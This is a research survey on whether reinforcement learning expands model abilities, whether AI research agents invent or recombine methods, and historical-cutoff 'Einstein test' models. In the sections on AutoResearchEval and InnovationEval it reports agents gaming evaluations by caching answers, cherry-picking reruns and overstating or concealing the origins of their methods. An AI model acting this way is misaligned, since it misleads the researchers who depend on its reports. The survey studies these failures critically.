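Verma concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model without expanding its abilities, and cancelled a longer run because of this result. But the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time, so the one lost problem could easily be chance. The trained model still solved none of the ten problems the starting model had failed, which is better evidence for Verma's conclusion. Verma also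 notes that the experiment did not test the ProRL recipe.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. This is too strong as a rule about benchmark averages, since both measures rose in the first two rows of the table. Bangera and Gupta still describe their result as sharpening, because the starting model could already solve 94.5% of the problems. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the extra 2.4 points would count as a small expansion.

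The effect also depends on the training problems and the method. Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K and tested each on six tasks. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, GRPO lowered both the share of problems solved within 16 attempts (pass@16) and the share solved within 32 (pass@32), mostly by a few points. They also tried evolution strategies, a method that makes copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy with the verifier, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. On average, this gave higher pass@16 and pass@32 than GRPO for every model, but usually a smaller gain in pass@1. Both methods learned from a verifier's rewards, so some of the narrowing must come from how GRPO uses them.

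Zhang, Lu and colleagues asked which of the trained model's choices produce its gain. They had the starting model write each solution, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained one does, recovered 35% of it. Forcing the starting model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places more than halved its accuracy, so the gain depends on choosing the right token in the right place.

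With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, against about 61% for either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the starting model narrowly misses significance. If the lead over the starting model is real, training taught the model useful decisions but reduced its variety elsewhere, and the two effects roughly cancelled in the trained model's pass@256. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that their results do not show that training created lines of reasoning the starting model lacked.

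### When new strategies do appear

The clearest case of a new strategy comes from an artificial task in which the researchers knew everything the model had been trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules that replace a letter with a string of letters, or a string with a letter. The training text applied one rule at a time. They then gave the model long strings and rewarded it for reducing each to the right letter, without checking whether the intermediate steps were valid.

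The harder problems took more single steps than the model could write in 256 tokens, so it had to combine steps into shortcuts. For example, if *ae* reduces to *c* and *bc* reduces to *a*, then *bae* can go straight to *a*. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although it had not trained on either level. It first became better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500.

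Training that only imitated successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off. It copied invalid shortcuts that happened to occur in successful attempts, whereas GRPO also lowered the probability of habits more common in failures. Shortcuts emerged reliably only if the original training text often contained several reductions in a row. Text with as many reductions but fewer in a row did not have the same effect.

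The experiment also worked when Qwen3-4B, a general language model, had to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits that were too long to simplify step by step, using 16 attempts per circuit. The starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. These strategies recombine familiar steps into new procedures. With a higher token limit, the starting model might also have solved many of the circuits step by step.

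Cai and colleagues tried to get the same kind of progress on ordinary mathematics with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, the curriculum raised average pass@256 on three benchmarks by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

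Before the curriculum, there were 538 cases across the five models in which a model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. Afterwards, the models could solve 226 of these. Some would have been solved by luck in a second set of attempts, but luck should also turn a similar number of solved problems into unsolved ones, and the totals imply only 38 such losses. The paper's figures for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are inconsistent, because its pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems but the count gives 86. Leaving that model out gives 173 of 452, so the conclusion does not depend on it. A more important caveat is that the teacher's solutions gave the models material that reward alone would not have provided, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can do with a little help from a teacher.

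Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put worked examples into some of the training prompts and gradually removed them. Their hardest test was Q, a little-used programming language for financial data. With no examples in the test prompts, the starting model solved 0% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 5.0% after ordinary GRPO and 26.3% after GRPO with the worked examples. Ordinary GRPO had mostly taught the model to write valid Q code, which it did 89% of the time, but not to solve the problems.

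### Why the findings conflict

The length of training matters, but extra steps on the same problems can make results worse. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps of 128 problems each, or about 29 passes through their 2,000 training problems, and pass@256 fell throughout. The NVIDIA run had 68 times as many tasks. The shortcuts in the artificial task took thousands of iterations to appear, but 60% of its training problems were solvable without them. Long training probably helps only while the model keeps getting problems that it solves sometimes but not always. A curriculum is a deliberate way to supply such problems.

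The starting model's knowledge of the domain has a similar effect. If the model already solves nearly every problem within a few hundred attempts, as on GSM8K, little is left to discover. If it has almost no knowledge of the domain, as with Q, most groups of attempts contain no full success and the model learns slowly. New strategies seem most likely in between, where the model can do the individual steps but has not learned to combine them.

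The studies also differ in how many failed attempts they count as "never". A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, and one that fails 1,024 times could have a rate of up to 0.3% (both at 95% confidence). No finite number of failures can show that the rate is zero. How much a low success rate matters in research depends on how long each attempt takes. A solution with a one in a thousand chance takes, on average, three and a half days to find with five-minute experiments, but 19 years with week-long ones. When experiments are that slow, training that makes a rare solution common is almost as valuable as training that reaches a solution the starting model could never have found.

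### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Apart from the small model in the artificial task, these studies used open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, most from the Qwen family or built on it. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models because laboratories generally do not release the versions from before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues saw no sign that larger models avoid the problem within the range of sizes they tested. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

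GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in a group fails, whatever the size of the model. A stronger starting model will succeed at least occasionally on harder problems, so GRPO can train it on problems that a small model would only fail. The measured losses are less likely to carry over, because they come mostly from runs of a few hundred steps on problems with short, checkable answers, where the model gets no feedback until it has finished. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

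Like the 1/*p* argument, pass@k assumes that attempts are independent. It can therefore understate what an agent finds by learning from its experiments, even if reinforcement learning has added no new strategies.

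## Do AI research agents invent methods or combine known ones?

In tests so far, research agents have mostly combined known methods. An agent with a clear score to improve and a few hours to work can often make a program better by adding established techniques one at a time, but it rarely finds an approach that specialists in the task would not recognise. People also build most of their research from known methods, and few studies have compared the two on the same test of novelty.

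### How to tell whether an idea is new

Researchers judge the novelty of an idea in four main ways. They ask experts who don't know where the idea came from, search published papers for the same idea, ask a language model for a rating, or carry the idea out and look at the result.

Carrying out an idea is the most laborious way to evaluate it, but it can reverse the judgment reviewers made from the proposal. In a study by Si and colleagues with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. When experts carried out ideas from both groups in a follow-up, the model's advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). An idea can look new because nobody has found a way to make it work, and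 someone who reads only the proposal may not notice. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the survey found no later results.

Expert ratings also depend on the experts' own interests. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) invited scientists to judge ideas that language models had derived from their recent preprints. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 scientists took part. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. None of the models proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) unless asked, whereas people did so more freely, a difference that a search for new methods would miss.

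Model judges can rate thousands of ideas cheaply, but their ratings can contradict those of experts. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, collected 1,434 research questions that published computer science papers had pursued. They gave six models the earlier work behind each question and asked each model for five questions of its own. In 50 cases, they compared the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with the published one, asking which was less obvious. Two experts, who did not know which question came from the model, chose the published one in 78% and 56% of cases. Two model judges chose it in only 8% and 18%, and mostly preferred GPT-5.5's question.

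The less decisive expert preferred the published question by 28 cases to 19, which could be chance. But even this expert chose the published question three times as often as either model judge did. The published questions had two advantages. They came from papers among the most cited tenth of their subfields, and a model had reconstructed them from the finished papers, with the benefit of hindsight. GPT-5.5 had the advantage of five tries for every published question.

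The experts described many of GPT-5.5's questions as narrow and too closely tied to one of the background papers. An automatic comparison of meanings would have missed this, because the published questions were more similar to the background papers (0.61 on average) than any model's questions were (0.55 to 0.60). A good question can use the vocabulary of earlier work and still open up a new line of research. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked a model judge to rate how closely each question was tied to its source on a scale from 0 to 3, the models' questions scored 1.00 to 1.55 and the published ones scored 0.47. Model judges may therefore be more useful for rating a specific property like this than for giving an overall novelty score.

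A search of the literature depends less on taste, but a program still has to decide how similar an idea can be to earlier work and still count as new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven novelty checks, most of them from systems that automate research. They rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 proposals that looked new and put the originals among the papers that each check could search, so a good check should have rejected the proposals. They also collected 400 language-model ideas that matched no earlier papers but partly matched later ones, which a good check should have accepted.

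| Novelty check | Rewritten papers rejected | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 95% | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% |

Only CoI-Agent's check did well on both. A research agent that relies on AI Scientist v1's check would discard about half of the ideas that people later found worth publishing, before running any experiments. Liu and colleagues did slightly better than CoI-Agent with a method that compares a proposal's claims with earlier work one at a time, so one familiar claim does not lead it to reject an otherwise new proposal. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the proposals and judged them in most of the checks, which is a weakness of the test.

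How Liu and colleagues found the 400 ideas is also evidence about what models can invent. Sonnet wrote 3,000 ideas based on 30 recent papers. For 407 of these, or 14%, a second model found at least one contribution in later papers and none in earlier ones, so Sonnet had proposed some things before anyone published them. However, the starting papers were chosen for having at least 50 later citations each, so natural next steps were likely to be published soon. The second model also checked only the eight closest papers from each period and could have missed an earlier version. The result shows that a model can anticipate where a field is going, but it is little evidence about ideas the field would not have reached by itself.

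### What agents do when only the score counts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, looked at finished work instead of proposals. In their evaluation, AutoResearchEval, they ran each of seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for a total of 756 runs. Each task started from a correct but deliberately weak program and gave the agent between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. The tasks involved training a model, speeding up software, solving puzzles or writing GPU code. An automatic verifier scored the final program from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution.

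Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, and the weakest model averaged 0.502. The range narrowed to 0.668 to 0.790 when only each model's best run on each task was counted, so the weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably. Almost all the changes worked when the agents ran them, and the models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on a measure of how reliably they turned their changes into working programs. They scored only 0.47 to 0.61 on a measure of how quickly they found a strong direction.

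Li and colleagues traced the origins of 252 solutions, taken from each model's best run on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes, edit history and agent's journal for each solution, then put it into one of eight categories based on whether a competent practitioner would recognise the core idea as a known technique. A solution could count as novel if it brought in a method from another field, recast the task as a different kind of problem, invented an algorithm for it or used a feature of its structure that standard methods ignore. A faster or neater version of a standard method did not count, and neither did a combination of twelve known optimisations. The researchers then checked every solution Opus had labelled novel.

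Combinations of known optimisations made up 111 of the 252 solutions (44%) and were the largest category for every model. Another 16 solutions exploited a weakness in the evaluation, for example by storing answers to inputs that the agent knew would come up again. GPT-5.5 produced half of these. Only three solutions kept the novel label:

- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit for comparing values that needs no spare working bits.
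- Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the parts of the image move, shifting them accordingly and correcting what was left over.
- LongCat-2.0 had to damage a neural network by flipping a few bits in its weights, and found a small group of bits in the normalisation layers that the whole network depends on.

The review's strictness explains part of the low count. Opus had instructions to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure, and the researchers checked only the solutions it labelled novel, so their check could lower the count but not raise it. Reviewing only the highest-scoring run also excludes any novel approach that scored below a standard one, and favours runs that cheated successfully.

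The tasks also gave agents little reason to look for anything new. Each had a standard technique, and the scoring gave no extra credit for originality. Three in 252 therefore measures what agents do when known methods are enough, and they might produce more original solutions if novelty were the goal.

In other ways, the review may have been generous. Kimi's solution uses motion much as video compression has for decades. The instructions also gave an example of novelty close to LongCat's solution, a search for the weight that makes a network collapse when set to zero. This may have steered Opus towards accepting the solution. Li and colleagues themselves say that none of the three solutions introduced a new basic technique. All three used familiar components in ways that standard approaches to the task would not suggest. In Boden's terms, they are closer to combinational or exploratory creativity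 than to transformational creativity.

Agents show the same preference for known techniques in a race to train a language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that the winning changes were mostly improvements to the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights after each batch. These included keeping the learning rate high for longer, limiting the size of updates and averaging the weights near the end of training. Human researchers had used all of these techniques for years, and the agents contributed by finding versions and settings that worked together.

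### Matching a method the models had never seen

In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye told agents to develop a new technique for improving a model after its initial training (post-training) and to beat a strong existing baseline. For comparison, they chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Any method with a similar benefit would have counted as a success. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

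Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's did, but Sol apparently copied earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put its gain at 15% when they compared the methods after similar training time and counted only improvements within the task.

A made-up example shows how much training time can matter. Suppose the baseline scores 50 and SDPO reaches 60 after one day, while another method reaches 51.5 after one day and 53.5 after two. The other method achieves 35% of SDPO's gain in two days, but only 15% in the time SDPO took. Which figure is more useful depends on whether time or final performance matters more, but a laboratory that pays for computing by the hour would care about the 15%.

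Both agents also reported results that overstated how well their methods worked. When they were making little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, and random variation made some of these look better. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model during training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were, although the agents' reasoning showed that the methods came from existing work. An automatic count of novel methods based on such write-ups would therefore be too high, as Zhao and colleagues' count of historically novel ideas may be.

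By the time the evaluation ended, newer models had probably trained on the SDPO paper. This spoiled the test of invention, but it allowed a test of whether a model could carry out a good idea it already knew. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by reimplementing part of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change added little to its score. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

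Given the failures of the informed models, Sol and Fable 5 might have failed to make SDPO work even if they had thought of it themselves. The 15% therefore reflects a shortage of ideas, trouble carrying them out, or both, and the evaluation cannot separate these. It does show that better ideas alone would not have closed the gap.

Testing agents on one method is also weak evidence of how often they would succeed on others. Suppose two models could each match half of all published training methods. Both would fail on a randomly chosen method a quarter of the time if their failures were independent, and half the time if they always failed on the same methods. SDPO was already known to work, so it was not a random choice either. Other human teams may have used as much computing time on the same problem and found nothing, but they would not appear in the comparison. To know whether the agents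 did badly for the resources they had, we would need to give several experts the same code and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, without access to the paper.

Owen and Bye plan to repeat the evaluation with more methods, which would make the success rate much more informative. They will need a regular supply of unpublished or very recent papers, because a method no longer tests invention once models have trained on it.

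### A community of 936 agents

Agents that choose their own questions might do more original work than agents with a fixed task. In November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists*, the largest study of such agents so far. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents over twelve weeks. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, reviewed each other's work and started their own journal. Most of their experiments trained or examined language models of at most 14 billion parameters.

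In the study, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agent papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour but 0.39 points lower for novelty. The rigour result does not apply to agents in general, because the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

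The other comparison covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It included 125 agent studies and 166 human papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. This fits the claim in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts than people.

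Some of the second gap must arise because conferences selected the human papers for novelty, while nobody selected the agent studies this way. If the conferences accepted one submission in four, the accepted papers with something new would make up 22.5% of all submissions. If no rejected paper contained anything new, that would also be the human share, about the same as the agents' 20%. But many rejected papers do introduce new methods, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

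The community's rules probably mattered as well. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the agents' studies supported their main hypothesis. Rewarding negative results is healthy in some ways, but it meant that an agent could do well without inventing anything. In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in an artificial setting they had built and stopped there. People who had asked the same questions turned their answers into methods or benchmarks that others could use. This contrast is more informative than the percentages because it compares work on the same questions.

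The preprint comparison avoids the conference filter but relies on model judges that read only the text. The study itself gives reasons to distrust such judges. In the agents' journal, text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Maier reports that all 21 text-only judging set-ups the study tested also failed a basic check with scrambled text. If the judges also favour model-written ideas, as they did in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study, the true difference in novelty could be larger than 0.39 points.

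### Do agents stall while experts keep improving?

Another concern is that agents make quick progress with standard techniques and then run out of ideas, while experts keep finding improvements. This claim goes back to RE-Bench, published in 2024 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. RE-Bench gave agents and human experts the same seven AI research tasks under equivalent conditions. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

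Each human attempt lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour budget covered four attempts, of which only the best counted. Part of the experts' advantage therefore came from differences between people, who may have tried different approaches to the same task. Agents could also divide their time into separate attempts, but they probably gained less from this because they tend to repeat themselves. The result is weaker evidence that a single expert would have kept improving after the first day.

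*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes the same pattern, in which agents are strong on short budgets and human experts are strong on long ones, but found no later results for the tests that showed it. More recent evaluations don't compare agents with humans, though they show whether agents' performance levels off.

Li and colleagues measured what share of its best score each agent reached with its first evaluated version, and how much of the remaining room for improvement it used afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 84% of its best score and then used only 16% of the remaining room. GPT-5.5 started at 45% and used 47%, and Opus 4.7 started at 53% and used 53%. So only Gemini can fairly be said to have stalled early. It also tested far fewer versions, about 2.5 per run compared with 10 for GPT-5.5 and nearly 12 for Opus, so it may simply have stopped testing new versions sooner.

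Longer runs can also help agents from 2025. In *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026), agents using models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results. Their weaknesses included impatience and a habit of reasoning from templates.

A stalled agent may also need only a reminder to try something different. Li and colleagues had a model improve the harness, the software around the agent. After every five saved changes, the new harness prompted the agent to check whether progress had levelled off, and suggested a larger change if it had. In one task, the agent then rewrote its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Moving slow code from Python to C is a standard technique, so the agent almost certainly knew about it already. However, the new harness brought no clear benefit on types of task unlike those used to develop it.

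We therefore should not use the 2024 evidence to predict how current agents compare with experts over several days. Current agents can make progress for longer than the original claim suggests, but we need a new test with human experts to learn whether the experts would still overtake them.

### Would human research pass the same tests?

One could reply that most human papers combine known methods too, and peer review gives some support for this. Liu and colleagues collected 160 papers in which a reviewer for a leading machine learning conference had identified a contribution as already established. The conference accepted 62 of them. A paper evidently does not need to be new in every part to be worth publishing, but these papers were selected because a reviewer had disputed their novelty, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

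*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* makes a more general argument against dismissing models' results as recombination. It draws on the psychologist Donald Campbell's theory that knowledge grows through blind variation, which produces many candidates, and selective retention, which keeps those that work. The paper argues that reinforcement learning with a verifier works this way. By the same reasoning, an autoresearch agent can gain knowledge from a change that combines familiar parts, if the experiment really tests the combination. This is a persuasive case that such results can count as knowledge, but it doesn't establish how often agents find useful combinations that people would have missed.

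Whether agents recombine more than people do is a question for studies with a human baseline, and these use very different ones:

| Study | Human baseline | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Researchers' ideas | Ratings of ideas, then of finished projects |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Questions from highly cited papers | Which question was less obvious |
| Li and colleagues | An expert solution to each task | Performance only |
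| Owen and Bye | One published method | Improvement over a baseline |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Preprints and accepted conference papers | Ratings and types of contribution |
| METR's RE-Bench | Experts doing the same tasks | Performance only |

None of these studies gave agents and people the same project, time and equipment and then compared the novelty of their results. RE-Bench came closest to matching the conditions but did not compare novelty. AutoResearchEval could fill this gap with fairly little extra work, because it already has an expert solution for each of its 36 tasks. Its novelty review covered only the agents' solutions. If the expert solutions were also mostly combinations of known optimisations, the agents' 44% would look ordinary.

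The reply that human papers also recombine known methods is strongest against AutoResearchEval, which has no human figure for novelty. It explains the other studies' results less well. Blinded experts found GPT-5.5's questions more obvious than people's, and agents in the 936-agent community rarely turned a finding into something that others could use. People may recombine known methods as much as agents do, but these results suggest that people choose broader questions and develop the answers further.

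If combining known methods is enough for much of research, agents that do it cheaply should still speed up the discovery of improvements. METR's *Q* (2026), a note from August, found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics, but had not changed dramatically for optimisation problems. The note covers only public results, so it would miss any improvements that laboratories kept private. Individual successes are a poor guide to the overall rate because reports favour successes and rarely allow a comparison with the human effort involved, as METR (2026) points out in another note.

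## Can a model rediscover a theory missing from its training text?

InnovationEval could test invention only until newer models were trained on text containing the answer. One way to avoid this problem is to train a model only on text from before a famous discovery, give it the evidence that scientists had at the time, and see whether it reaches the theory. This is known as the Einstein test. The few attempts so far have mostly failed, but the models were too weak for their failures to show much about language models in general.

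### Choosing a date and a discovery

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described the best-known version of this test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*), Hassabis sees this as a test for general AI.

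The training cutoff determines how much of the discovery is left to make. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907. It holds that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region, so a person in a sealed lift cannot tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or speeding up in empty space. A complete collection of text up to 1911 would include this principle, which is general relativity's central physical idea, and the model would only have to find the curved geometry and the equations. Developers would need a cutoff before 1907 to test whether a model could think of the principle itself.

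Ideally, a fair test begins with independent experts choosing the discovery without telling the developers, who could otherwise prepare the model for it. The experts assemble the training text and ensure the system has no other source of information. They then describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without stressing the facts that turned out to matter. If the system asks for an experiment, the experts supply the result, as long as scientists of the period could have obtained it. The attempt ends when the system answers or gives up, and it succeeds only if the answer is equivalent to the historical theory or better.

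### Models from 1900, 1913 and 1930

Nobody has published a test that strict. The most direct attempt comes from Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher who wanted a model trained on no text from after 1900 to arrive at quantum theory and relativity. For a project called Machina Mirabilis, Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens. Hla then trained it further on old physics texts and on questions with answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on observations that 19th-century physics could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version, gives as examples radioactive decay, the radiation from hot bodies, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

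Hla's prompts described such observations and, for general relativity, the thought experiment with the lift. Given the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets of energy. But most attempts failed, and 张 reports that the model mainly imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related. Version 6 scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later version did better. The 0.58 is hard to interpret because the card does not explain how answers are scored. It also comes from the training step at which the score peaked, so it probably slightly overstates the model's ability.

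The answer about pulses is less impressive than it sounds. Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so part of the idea was already in the old texts. Einstein added that the energy of each packet depends on the light's frequency, which explains why faint blue light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light cannot. Someone who knew about photons also had to pick this answer out from the failures, which a scientist in 1900 could not have done.

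*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tried something similar with astronomy, using a model with only 110 million parameters and about 30 million tokens of text. The model sometimes produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but never a coherent argument for it. Such statements became rarer after further training on Earth-centred astronomy, which fits the earlier point that training pulls a model towards its data. But even after this training, only 1.9% of its outputs put the Earth at the centre, so it had barely adopted the theory it was supposed to depart from.

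Two larger historical models have not yet been given an Einstein test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text includes general relativity, so Levine and colleagues suggest testing the model on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They have published an easier test, in which models trained on pre-1931 text were given a few example Python programs and had to write new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a few. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one, the model turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

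Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, introduced TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and made about 2.6 passes through 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They also compared historical models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science:

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
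| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the questions have four options, so GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder ones. These scores are for the base models, and Hla's extra physics training may have helped. Modern wording also puts historical models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in an older style, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%. Even so, a model that struggles with school science is unlikely to discover quantum theory, whatever language models in general can or can't do.

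### Leaks, poor text and hints

A success would also be hard to trust, because later knowledge gets into the training text. Talkie-1930 could answer questions about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues attribute this to misdated documents and to modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that a library had filed under the year of their first issue.

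Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking each model about 1,744 historical events. The version of TypewriterLM with the best recall gave correct information about 0.6% of the events after its cutoff and 20.3% of the events before it. Because it recalled so few of the earlier events, the test would have missed most leaks of this kind. Relative to the model's recall of earlier events, the leakage was about 3%. Historical events are also a poor guide to leaked physics, since one modern textbook in the training text could spoil a test of relativity without affecting the model's answer to a question about Czechoslovakia.

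The standard base model of GPT-1900 "includes some post-1900 data", according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, another of Hla's model cards. Hla built a separate version without that data, but the leak could have contributed to any near miss from the standard version. *GPT-1905*, which Hla published under the account name mhla, describes a model of the same size with about 40 billion tokens and a cutoff just before special relativity. That date would suit a test of the equivalence principle, although the model is still small.

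Using modern models in post-training can also introduce later ideas. GPT-1900 was trained on answers written by modern models, while Claude models judged Talkie's answers and took part in its practice conversations. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of function words. Claude still wrote some of the questions, which people checked for modern knowledge.

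Models also learn less from old text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. TypewriterLM's training text is entirely in English, but Einstein and Planck published their main papers in German. The collection of Royal Society papers makes up only 0.13% of the training text, though the books in it also include science.

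The models best able to handle the mathematics of general relativity were trained on text that describes the theory, and models trained without such text are weak. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff early enough to exclude general relativity would leave less text.

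Hints make a task easier, so success with them is weaker evidence of ability and failure is stronger evidence that the ability is missing. Hla's lift prompt gave GPT-1900 the thought experiment behind the equivalence principle. Even the choice of the photoelectric effect was a hint, because it singled out, from all the open questions of the time, a puzzle that later proved fundamental. GPT-1900 mostly failed despite this help. If a much stronger model failed with the same prompts, that would be real evidence of a missing ability.

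### Hiding the names instead of the text

Another approach uses a modern model but disguises the discovery. In October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations at a time and asked which was the reinterpretation of the existing theory. One pair set relativity against the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept an undetectable ether that fills space. The model saw each case with its normal names, with every name replaced, and with the names replaced and the statistics removed. Each case appeared twelve times in each form:

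| Case | Names shown | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or dust that dims distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the advantage disappeared without the names. Relativity was the exception, apparently because its formula, (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), is recognisable under any names. The paper interprets this as the model recalling these episodes instead of judging the explanations.

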